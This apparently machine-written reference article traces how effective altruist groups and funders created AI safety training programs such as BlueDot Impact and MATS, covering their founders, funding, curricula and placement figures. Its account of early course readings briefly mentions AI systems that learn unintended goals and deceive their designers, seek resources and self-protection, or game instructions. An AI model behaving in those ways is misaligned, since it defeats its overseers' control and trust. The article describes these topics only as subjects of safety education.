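# Effective altruist origins of AI safety training and fellowship programs

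## What effective altruism is and how it came to fund AI safety training

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people for research or policy work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The best known include BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, ARENA, a technical bootcamp, and MATS, a research fellowship. Many such programs began in the early 2020s in effective altruism (EA) student groups or with EA grants. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. AI has since become a huge industry and universities now teach it, so people can find these programs without encountering EA, though it is harder to establish how many do.

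### From charity evaluation to AI

Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s, when several groups with overlapping interests came together. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, attracted donors who wanted evidence that their money worked. In Oxford, Giving What We Can asked its members to pledge a share of their income, and in 2011 some of the same people started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. A more futurist circle formed around the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and LessWrong, a discussion site for self-described rationalists who want to reason better. The movement's name comes from a December 2011 vote, in which the two Oxford groups chose to call their joint charity the "Centre for Effective Altruism". They intended the charity to be a legal shell with no public presence.

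AI was part of effective altruism before the movement took that name. The phrase "effective altruism" had appeared in 2003 on a futurist wiki, where a contributor argued that donors would do more good by supporting work on the singularity, the hoped-for arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, than by giving to an AIDS foundation.

Effective altruists usually choose problems by their size, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Favouring neglected problems leads them towards causes that look obscure or exaggerated to outsiders. The movement's website gives the example of AI alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to further human values. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the site, covers malaria, factory farming and pandemics as well as AI.

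The argument for prioritizing AI risk starts with scale. Leading companies are trying to build systems that match or exceed people at every task. If they succeed, the change could rival the Industrial Revolution, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands or leave humans unable to control the systems. Loss of control is an existential risk because it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which would also affect everyone who might have lived later. This matters especially to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The argument also rests on neglect. *Effective altruism in depth* compares a few thousand alignment researchers with the hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, who are making AI more powerful.

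In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky called tractability his biggest reservation about the cause, but announced that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, would devote more senior staff time to AI that year than to its other causes. He made AI a priority partly because he now saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. That made research on current methods more likely to still be relevant when it arrived. Conversations about open technical problems had also convinced him that there was work to do immediately. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify the work.

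Karnofsky also argued that even if early research proved useless, having more technically skilled people thinking about the risks could matter later, and that philanthropy is good at giving a young field slow, steady support. He noted that most organisations working on the problem had ties to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning.

Many effective altruists never accepted this ranking. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, the person who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy estimated in 2021 that there were only "a few thousand" people in the world who would call themselves primarily longtermist. The estimate multiplied about 6,500 active effective altruists by the 40% who had named the long-term future as their top cause in a survey.

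### The institutions that recur

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In the press release about its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 and presented the change as a move from one main donor to several.

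In the early years, the part of Open Philanthropy that mattered most for AI safety training was a small team tasked with increasing the number of people working on longtermist projects. *Open Phil's longtermist EA movement-building team is hiring* lists among the team's grantees 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central charity; and Lightcone Infrastructure, the parent organisation of LessWrong, the main rationalist website.

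Two smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also appear often. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes many grants to individuals. In January 2022, for example, it granted Marius Hobbhahn $30,000 for AI safety research, according to fund records copied by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

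People heard about programs through student groups, the EA Forum, which is the movement's discussion site, and LessWrong, which shares many of the EA Forum's readers. *AI safety university groups* counted more than 80 EA groups at universities in 2022, of which only 16 ran substantial AI safety activities. That number had risen to about 30 by November.

### Why the field wanted training

A co-founder of BlueDot Impact recalls in *How educational courses help build fields* that newcomers to AI safety in 2020 got two pieces of advice. The first was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical posts, but the posts were in no order and beginners could not tell the seminal ones from the half-baked. The second was to talk to researchers, which took up the researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask. Effective altruists had spent years promoting AI safety as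 a pressing problem, so many people wanted to help but had nowhere to begin. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022) gave much the same reason for writing a curriculum for students who already knew machine learning, which was that interest did not help people who had only a list of posts and papers to work from.

AI safety had too few teachers, and reading lists could not solve that. *Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research* estimated in mid-2022 that only 100 to 200 people did technical AI safety research full time. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, said in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* that this held the field back because newcomers need a working model of the problem. The easiest way to get one, he said, is to copy it from someone who has it, which requires being able to question that person.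 Doctoral supervisors would normally fill this role, but few professors worked on AI safety. An organiser of the Cambridge course that became BlueDot thought that persuading more of them to do so would be valuable and extremely difficult.

Money looked plentiful by comparison. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes and that there were about 7,400 active members, but warned that all the figures were extremely rough. Committed funds had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, and membership had grown by about 14% in the latest year. An example with invented round numbers illustrated the gap. If EA donors had $50 billion and employed 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, wages would cost $225 million a year. A 2% return on the capital would yield $1 billion, leaving $775 million a year with nobody to spend it on.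 The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, leaves $125 million.

Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* in 2022 that the time of "aligned longtermists" seemed scarcer than money, and that her team would now spend more to save their time. The team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. Zabel could imagine spending tens of millions more on things including the Cambridge course AGI Safety Fundamentals and university AI safety groups. The funder was worried about a shortage of people who both had the skills and shared its aims, so the training programs it paid for taught the subject and usually tried to pass on its concerns as well.

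Not all applicants felt this abundance. In the same *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, JJ Hepburn of the nonprofit AI Safety Support suspected that a lack of money was not limiting the main organisations' growth, while a researcher who had left the field called money the biggest barrier. Both could be right, since a foundation may have more money than it can find uses for while someone between jobs cannot cover six months of rent. A fellowship with a stipend addresses both problems.

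### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

A course is part-time guided reading and discussion. AGI Safety Fundamentals, which many later courses copied, ran for eight weeks and ended in a project. Groups of four to six met with a facilitator for 90 minutes each week. A bootcamp is a few weeks of full-time technical training. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab in Berkeley, designed an early one to turn strong Python programmers into machine learning engineers. A fellowship is months of paid, usually mentored work in research or policy. Its participants are called fellows, and the group admitted to one round is called a cohort.

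People usually take these programs in order of commitment, starting with the smallest. According to *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, somebody who applies to MATS with no other experience has little chance and would do better to start with BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR, a part-time program of mentored research projects. The hoped-for next step after a fellowship is a job at a research organisation, an AI company or a government body. Some people go on to another fellowship instead, which happens often enough that organisers call it "fellowship hopping".

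### November 2022

Two events in one month changed the conditions under which these programs recruit, and they make 2023 a natural dividing line.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent donors and was later convicted of fraud. In the 2021 estimate, 80,000 Hours had attributed $16.5 billion of the $46 billion to the FTX team and noted that the company's value could easily fall by 80% in a crash. The entire $16.5 billion was lost, and the FTX Foundation, which had been inviting applications for longtermist projects in 2022, shut down. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors had also lost wealth as Meta's shares fell, paused its longtermist grants and later resumed them with stricter criteria, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

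This weakened the claim that people were scarcer than money. The title of a later LessWrong post, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, states the reverse, and a commenter from the research nonprofit FAR added that most people's funding now came, directly or indirectly, from Coefficient Giving. Supervisors remained scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a more recent review, finds a strong supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them.

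On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, some people in the field had objected to a public course on AI safety because it might draw attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, and tempt others to build it. The BlueDot co-founder writes in *How educational courses help build fields* that after ChatGPT, AGI was regularly in the news and a course could add little to the attention. The release also let people come to the subject through a newspaper, a job or a degree. By 2025 Harvard and MIT students could apply for a university course on AI safety. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) reports that applicants had to replicate a variant of a published experiment on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

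FTX's bankruptcy and ChatGPT's release were 19 days apart, which makes it hard to interpret differences between the periods before and after them. If a smaller share of applicants mentions effective altruism after 2022, the movement may be sending fewer people, or the same number among a much larger pool of applicants.

### Four links

A program can be "EA" in several ways, any of which can be true without the others. Its founders may have belonged to the movement, and its money may come from EA funders. It may recruit through EA groups, websites and advisers. What it teaches and what it selects for may also reflect the movement's concern with existential risk.

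Longtermism motivated Coefficient Giving's early grants on AI policy, but there were too few longtermists to fund. The lead grantmaker wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that the vast majority of the grants supported people who, as far as the writer knew, had no sympathy with longtermism and may never have heard of it. Similarly, a fellowship can have founders from an EA student group and a grant from Coefficient Giving, but a cohort of engineers who answered an advertisement. Some organisers see this as a problem. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* says that many people accepted by research programs do not care much about reducing existential risk. It suggests sessions on why this matters, but doubts whether they would help. A program that added such sessions would be strengthening its curriculum's ties to EA because it had come to recruit less from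 the movement.

Recruitment is the hardest of the four to observe because one person may pass through several channels. A mid-career grantmaker who commented on the same overview had been vaguely aware of both EA and AI safety for years before a Coefficient Giving job advertisement on LinkedIn prompted them to act. A college classmate who worked at Coefficient Giving then sent them links to 80,000 Hours and similar advisers, and they later completed a BlueDot course. Such a person could reasonably answer LinkedIn, a friend or 80,000 Hours when asked on a form how they had heard of BlueDot.

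## BlueDot Impact and the Cambridge reading groups

BlueDot Impact grew out of a discussion group in Cambridge, England, whose members read a paper or blog post about AI safety and then met to talk about it. In 2020 the group was the only regular AI safety activity in the city, but newcomers could not follow the discussion and stopped coming, and the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas.

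In November 2020, Dewi Erwan of the effective altruist group EA Cambridge discussed this with Richard Ngo, a Cambridge doctoral student and former research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. Ngo offered to put together a structured introduction. Between January and March 2021, ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world tried it out in two groups, led by Ngo and Evan Hubinger, so that they could later teach it themselves.

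When EA Cambridge opened a second round to the public that May, Erwan expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. The organisers accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators to lead their discussions. Pandemic lockdowns may have helped by making online programs more attractive.

The format came from the "EA Fellowship", an introductory discussion program that university EA groups already ran. Ngo assigned existing texts because he had no time to write many new ones. An earlier project called RAISE had tried and failed to build an AI safety course from original material. In late 2021, one of its organisers attributed the Cambridge course's success to its use of existing texts rather than to money or senior staff, because using them left the team free to concentrate on teaching.

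Erwan said one benefit of the course was that more effective altruists now understood AI risk, which might help them choose between causes. For the third round, in early 2022, Cambridge EA's *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme* offered facilitators £800 and listed the group's legal entity, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, as the organiser. That round had a separate governance syllabus, which Ngo wrote with organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group.

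### The founders and the new organisation

Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022, after demand for the courses grew sharply. The date comes from *Jamie Bernardi* (Bernardi, 2023), an article for the alumni magazine of St John's College, Cambridge.

Erwan had been executive director of EA Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022), and was also biosecurity adviser to the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative. After a physics degree, Bernardi spent two years as a machine learning engineer at Audio Analytic, a start-up that taught machines to recognise sounds such as breaking glass. He then worked with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on an algorithm that requests human help when it predicts that its action will cause harm. He left his job on a grant to continue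 this research, but he was soon mainly running the AI safety course for EA Cambridge.

Saunter had also studied at St John's. Tech Can't Save Us' *Courses on AI Safety and Biosecurity with Will Saunter* (2024) introduced him as BlueDot's biosecurity lead. His tie to effective altruism is less direct than the other two founders'. BlueDot Impact announced in 2022 that its founders were the team mainly responsible for the earlier courses on AI safety and alternative proteins, which suggests that Saunter had also worked on them at EA Cambridge.

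That announcement appeared on the EA Forum but does not mention effective altruism or EA Cambridge. It describes the new organisation as a way for the team to concentrate on courses. Soon afterwards, BlueDot Impact wrote in a call for applications on the same forum that it had "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism".

Accounts for a wider public leave this out. In the college magazine, Bernardi writes that he met his co-founders while working as an independent researcher in Cambridge. One of them had already developed courses on "some of the world's most pressing problems" and needed someone to take charge of the one on AI safety. He mentions a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation but does not name the foundation or mention effective altruism. BlueDot Impact's *About us* traces the organisation to "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" and does not mention the movement either.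 BlueDot Impact's 2026 job-board profile adds that a handful of people at Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety and could not find where to start.

BlueDot's account has also varied with its audience. In a study he published for effective altruist readers about the 2022 course, Erwan wrote that he and Bernardi had run it while working at EA Cambridge. The nearly identical version on BlueDot Impact's own blog omits that detail.

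None of these accounts is false, since the reading groups did meet in Cambridge. But someone who knew BlueDot only from its website would have no reason to connect it with effective altruism, and could truthfully report no contact with the movement even though an EA group had created the course.

### How the course works

Applicants in 2021 filled in a form with open questions, such as what they would like to learn about AI safety. Some wrote a lot and others wrote a single sentence. Erwan later thought the organisers had probably turned down good candidates for being brief. The organisers ranked people by their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skills and career stage, and used the rankings to group participants with similar backgrounds.

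Participants read for about two hours before each 90-minute discussion on Zoom. The facilitator had a guide with suggested questions and could add context that the texts lacked. After seven weeks of discussion, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on their own project. About 120 of the 168 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Many had trouble with the project and said they wanted more time, a collaborator or more help from an expert.

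Facilitators were often not much more senior than the people they taught. The organisers roughly classified only four of the 28 as having machine learning experience at doctoral or professional level. In 2022 the team was still sending last-minute messages to acquaintances to find enough facilitators, and the shortage limited how many people it could teach. BlueDot Impact later responded by hiring "Teaching Fellows", who each lead five to ten courses, working half-time or full-time. Candidates first lead a mock discussion so that BlueDot can judge their teaching.

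BlueDot also automated most of the administration. In 2022, two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one person spent another three months running the course. By 2024, software assessed applicants against set criteria and formed the groups, so logistics took about a fifth of one person's time. BlueDot also began to record attendance, broke up groups that too few people attended, and moved the remaining members to other groups.

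BlueDot still had difficulty keeping participants to the end of the course. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that half of the participants completed a project, up from 36% in the March round. Attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%, perhaps because BlueDot had made the course a week longer. These rates are high for online teaching, where only about a fifth of students finish a typical open course.

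BlueDot Impact's current courses are free, and it describes their two formats as five hours a day for five days or five hours a week for five weeks. Groups now have about eight members, and each unit combines two to three hours of reading with a two-hour discussion. The introductory course, AGI Strategy, takes 25 hours in total, about the same as the reading and discussions in 2021 (seven weeks at three and a half hours a week). The five-day format lets someone with a job complete the course during a week of leave instead of over seven weeks.

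AGI Strategy is open to people of any background, and BlueDot recommends taking it before the others. Technical AI Safety takes 30 hours and assumes a basic understanding of how developers train large language models. Technical participants can then take a separate 30-hour project course with weekly mentoring. The 2021 course was meant to do all of this in a single program for both undergraduates and working engineers.

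### What participants read

The first three weeks of Ngo's November 2021 syllabus covered why advanced AI might be dangerous, and most of the readings came from effective altruists and rationalists. Nate Soares of MIRI set out the background claims. Karnofsky summarised a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, based on the computing power needed to train networks as large as a human brain. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a chapter of *Superintelligence* that almost any goal would give a very capable AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Hubinger and colleagues described how a system might learn goals other than those its designers rewarded, and might then deceive them. The exceptions were an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton and a DeepMind article on systems that follow an instruction literally while defeating its purpose.

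The next two weeks covered possible solutions and looked much more like a university course. Participants watched a lecture by Sergey Levine on imitation learning and read OpenAI's work on training models from human feedback. They also read a proposal to have two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. The sixth week covered interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, and MIRI's mathematical research on idealised agents. The seventh was about governance, and all four of its readings came from longtermist researchers or funders.

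The outline names 27 core readings, not counting the optional introduction to machine learning. By a rough count, 18 came from people or organisations in the effective altruist and rationalist communities, and nine from AI companies or academic researchers. These groups overlap. Paul Christiano, for example, co-wrote OpenAI papers and also wrote essays for the Alignment Forum. Still, effective altruists and rationalists contributed most of the arguments for worrying about AI, while machine learning researchers contributed most of the techniques.

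Some participants noticed the imbalance. A few found the readings abstract or "philosophical" and wanted more about current machine learning. One concluded that the AI safety community was too insular and needed to talk to other disciplines. A participant from the first round pointed out that the revised syllabus's required readings on goals now took for granted that AGI would pursue large-scale goals. This person had assumed the same until an earlier reading presented it as an open question. Ngo agreed and swapped in a report that examined the assumption. The report improved the argument, but its author, Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, came from the same circle as the other authors.

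The course made people somewhat more worried. Of the 83 participants who returned the final survey, 42% said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% said they had become less concerned, and 49% had not changed their minds. Some of those who became less concerned said they had come to appreciate how much researchers disagreed. Half of the participants responded to the survey, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to respond.

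After 2022, BlueDot drew on a wider range of advisers. In the introduction to an interview with Bernardi, Pour (2023) named the Cambridge professor David Krueger and Ngo as collaborators on the courses. Bernardi said the advisers included researchers at OpenAI, the RAND Corporation, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge's Machine Learning Group. A later version of the alignment course dropped agent foundations, the mathematical work associated with MIRI.

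The account of the danger has changed too. The 2021 syllabus began from the idea that an AI might acquire goals of its own. Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), an interview with BlueDot's first employee, describes a "defense-in-depth" approach, in which several imperfect safeguards back each other up. It covers three threats: weaker human oversight in high-risk settings such as warfare, terrorism with biological weapons, and the concentration of wealth and power. People who work in national security or civil liberties would recognise all three without having read Bostrom.

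AGI Strategy covers AI developers' incentives, the risks and ways to contribute, while Technical AI Safety teaches current safety techniques and their gaps. The sources of recent readings are easiest to see in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches. Its audio series, *BlueDot Narrated* (2023), includes an Anthropic article on whether language models could help people make biological weapons, a paper published by a security policy centre in Geneva and a post by BlueDot itself. BlueDot has also recorded a journal article, and an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, of whether AI companies' tests measure the risk properly. Biosecurity has its own literature, so the AI courses may rely more heavily on older safety writing. But AI companies now publish far more about dangerous capabilities than they did in 2021, so course designers need forum posts much less.

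### Growth, and the move beyond courses

BlueDot Impact reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. It calls the 2022 course its first, although EA Cambridge had already run two rounds in 2021 and began the 2022 round months before BlueDot existed. The 2022 alignment course made 342 offers, so the 400 probably includes the governance track.

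The figures for 2023 and 2024 are more likely to be cumulative than annual. That would mean BlueDot trained about 2,600 people in 2024 and more than 6,000 in the next two years. If the figures were annual, it would have trained about 4,800 people by the end of 2024. But BlueDot Impact still gave its total as "over 5,000" when it had raised $35 million, which was only after a large funding round in 2025. That would leave very few new participants in the year it began running courses monthly. Either way, most of its alumni first took a course after the release of ChatGPT.

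BlueDot moved from Cambridge to London in 2023 and made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. Bernardi has left for AI policy research and took part in a 2024 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to *Jamie Bernardi*, a profile by the think tank IAPS, where he later became a fellow.

BlueDot Impact's work now goes beyond teaching. In a post about a planned "startup studio", it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full time on AI safety and argued that the world needed 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. Courses alone seemed unlikely to produce that many, so BlueDot would also look for founders, give them a well-defined problem and help them raise money. The first problem it chose was stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics.

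BlueDot Impact also runs in-person programs for people who have already decided to work on AI safety and want to enter the field quickly. It gives rapid grants of up to $20,000 for projects and events, and grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for changing careers, starting organisations or informing the public. It has awarded $12.6 million in total. An alumnus can now learn about the field, meet people and get money to live on while looking for a job, all through BlueDot. In 2021, that person would have had to apply for the money from a separate funder that didn't know them, probably an effective altruist one.

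### How many graduates find "impactful roles"

BlueDot Impact states on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It does not say there what counts as an impactful role, how many people have graduated or how it collected the data.

The definition could change the result greatly. BlueDot Impact's post about its startup studio referred to placing people in "impactful jobs at AI companies, governments and non-profits". An engineer hired to make a company's models more capable might count under that description, although many people in AI safety think such work adds to the danger. Someone living on a BlueDot career grant might also count, in which case BlueDot could raise the percentage by making more grants.

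The denominator matters almost as much. Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, an event notice from a nonprofit that helps people start AI safety organisations, gave a figure of about 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs" out of more than 5,000 people trained, or about 20%. About three-quarters of BlueDot's participants typically complete their course, so if only they count as graduates, the share rises to about 27%. Some of the 1,000 may also have had such jobs before they enrolled, since BlueDot says it has trained government policymakers and technical staff at leading AI companies.

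BlueDot has published one outcome study with a clear method, *2022 AI Alignment Course*, which appeared on LessWrong in June 2024. Staff read the applications of the 342 people who had received offers and judged that 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, they checked the same people's LinkedIn profiles and personal websites and sent them a survey. They found 123 working on AI safety more or less full time, an increase of 105. BlueDot reports this as a rise from 5% to 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

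In the study, BlueDot also tried to separate the people the course had changed from those who would have entered the field anyway. Of the 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot credits the course with helping them do so sooner. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan. After reading their survey answers, BlueDot concluded that most of them would not have been in the field without the course. The course cost about £440 a student, or some £150,000 in total, which comes to £7,500 for each of those 20.

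This evaluation is careful by the standards of the field, but BlueDot was assessing its own course and had to infer people's motives from online profiles. It also had no comparison group, although it could have looked up the 108 applicants it turned down for the same round. They were probably weaker candidates on average, but their progress would have given some idea of how many people entered AI safety without the course between 2022 and 2024, when the number of jobs was growing. Bernardi has acknowledged that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so its organisers never learn what participants would have done without it. One early reader objected that BlueDot had equated working on AI safety with having an impact, when people can do good in many other jobs.

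The 2022 results therefore only loosely support the newer claim. About 31% of that cohort moved into AI safety within two years, so 25% within six months would be a faster rate, from a much larger and more varied group of students. This is possible because there are more jobs now and BlueDot also counts roles outside AI safety. But only 20 of the 105 people who moved in the earlier study appeared to owe the change to the course. If the same proportion held today, about five of the 25 graduates in every hundred who find such a role would owe it to the course, which would at most have helped the other 20 find one sooner.

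## MATS and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. Its first participants came from the Cambridge course that became BlueDot. In late 2021 the organisers asked the course's facilitators to suggest promising students, and considered no one else. They ran the program for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university body that effective altruists at Stanford had helped set up in 2020.

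### A class on human extinction

SERI grew out of an undergraduate course. Stephen Luby, a Stanford epidemiologist, wrote to Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask whether he wanted to teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had spent 30 years on climate change and had earlier studied the role of computers in nuclear war, agreed immediately. By its second year the class had about 100 students and covered nuclear war, climate change, plagues and uncontrollable AI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

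The two professors had come to the subject on their own, and effective altruists noticed their class after it had started. Luby recalled that someone from the movement got in touch, "maybe Kuhan", and that Open Philanthropy did too. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism. SERI launched in May 2020 as an alliance between Stanford's effective altruism community and three Stanford bodies, with the professors in charge. Open Philanthropy funded its first program, which Jeyapragasan helped to design. The program offered undergraduates $7,500 each for summer research projects.

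AI was only one of SERI's interests. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors, describes reading groups on AI safety, biosecurity and *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. SERI also held conferences and ran a summer research program with researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Climate change was the most common subject among the first summer proposals.

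SERI still exists and lists symposia for 2025 and 2026 on its website. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* lists nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and extreme climate change among the risks it works on, but not AI, though the 2026 symposium was about emerging technologies. MATS, the fellowship SERI started, is now much better known in AI safety than SERI.

### From a trial to a separate charity

Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang started MATS. The only mentor was Evan Hubinger, who had led one of the two trial groups for the Cambridge course. The MATS trial lasted six weeks and paid participants for ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, then each explained and extended an existing piece of research, usually a post from the Alignment Forum. Hubinger read the results and decided who would go on to two months of research on problems from his own list. The organisers wanted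 people who would reason about alignment from first principles rather than run experiments.

About five people reached the research stage, including Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS. "I didn't co-found MATS," Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He gave the credit to Warlop and Zhang.

The next round, in summer 2022, was open to anyone. It had 31 fellows and seven mentors, and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022) announced it in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. They believed that many potential researchers had enough talent but lacked contacts, colleagues, savings or a tolerance for risk. One reader replied that the program was itself risky, because fellows would get a place in Berkeley only if a two-week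 trial with their mentor went well, and a student who failed the trial would have lost the chance of another summer job.

By that autumn, MATS was a joint project of SERI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), according to the announcement *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*. BERI is a nonprofit through which Open Philanthropy had funded the early program. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and Conjecture, an AI safety company, also helped. SERI could not pay anyone, so the Long-Term Future Fund provided stipends. The announcement suggested that fellows might later apply to that fund or to the FTX Future Fund for grants to work independently. Applications closed on 24 October 2022, 18 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

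Zhang left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and Warlop left soon afterwards. Kidd and Christian Smith took over. In their review of the summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues already called the program "MATS, formerly SERI MATS". Kidd says that he and Smith "refounded" it as a separate charity because it had outgrown its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that held its money. This may be why MATS's website calls them both co-founders. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records a later grant made directly to the new charity. MATS once stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

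Kidd organised the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021, while doing a doctorate in physics there, according to his EA Forum profile. His biography on MATS's website includes the doctorate and his research for SERI but leaves out the group. BlueDot's founders similarly told their story differently to different audiences. Smith's biography includes no effective altruist role. He studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford and did research at CERN.

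Ties to effective altruism are easier to find among the staff who choose fellows than among those who support them. The head of the team that selects fellows and mentors used to work as an organiser for effective altruist and AI safety groups in Boston. The person in charge of recruiting fellows spent several years designing selection systems for organisations in both fields. The research managers, who help fellows with their projects, include a former American diplomat, a former data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and a former actuary. Several research managers came to AI safety through a course run by BlueDot, whose board chair also sits on the MATS board.

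### How a cohort works

MATS chooses its mentors first. Its staff give two reasons in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues): how much money they can raise depends partly on how much funders like the mentors, and mentors are the best judges of who could contribute to their research.

Researchers who want to be mentors submit an expression of interest. In 2023 the directors asked how much each applicant's research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could open up a new approach. They also considered what the applicant would do without MATS, so a professor with a steady supply of doctoral students might rank lower. Because a cohort of about 60 was large relative to a field of some 500 technical researchers, they worried about pushing the whole field towards one kind of work.

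These choices tie MATS to effective altruism regardless of who applies. An applicant may never have heard of the movement, but the projects on offer come from mentors MATS picked for their chance of reducing catastrophic risk.

The directors then divided the places among the mentors. Of the mentors surveyed, 95% said that one more fellow would take time away from their own projects, which gave them good reason to be selective. Each mentor set their own tests and questions, and in winter 2023-24 they accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. One mentor had accepted nobody the summer before. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, admitted 30 people to a month of remote training and kept ten.

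Applying to many mentors could therefore mean going through many separate selection processes. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who had 40 mentors to choose from, interviewed with twelve and received five offers, then took a different opportunity.

The main program now lasts ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. Fellows work full time on a research project, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually see a research manager weekly. Halfway through, they write a plan, which in past cohorts explained what danger the project addressed and how the work could reduce it. At the end, they present their results at a symposium.

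About three-quarters of fellows then stay on for an extension of six to twelve months, and extensions make up roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS. In 2023, MATS accepted 25 of the 33 people who applied for one. It considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade for the research plan and whether the fellow had won outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS treated a grant as independent evidence that the research was good, so funders from the effective altruist movement helped decide who stayed. By 2026, according to *Applying to MATS*, the decision rested on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review. MATS now funds the extensions itself.

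MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety. Many were already heading there. When asked what they would have done without MATS, 24% of the winter 2023-24 fellows said alignment research on their own and 13% said alignment research with a mentor. Kidd accepts this and says the program aims more to speed up people who have chosen AI safety than to convert others. Most fellows therefore first encountered the subject elsewhere. If effective altruism helped bring them in, it probably did so one or two steps earlier, through a student group, a website or a course.

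### Central review in 2026

Applications to MATS grew about fivefold between winter 2023-24 and summer 2026, while the number of places nearly doubled. In the winter round, 429 people applied and 63 (15%) became fellows. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and 120 (just over 5%) received offers. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, up from about 20 mentors in the earlier round.

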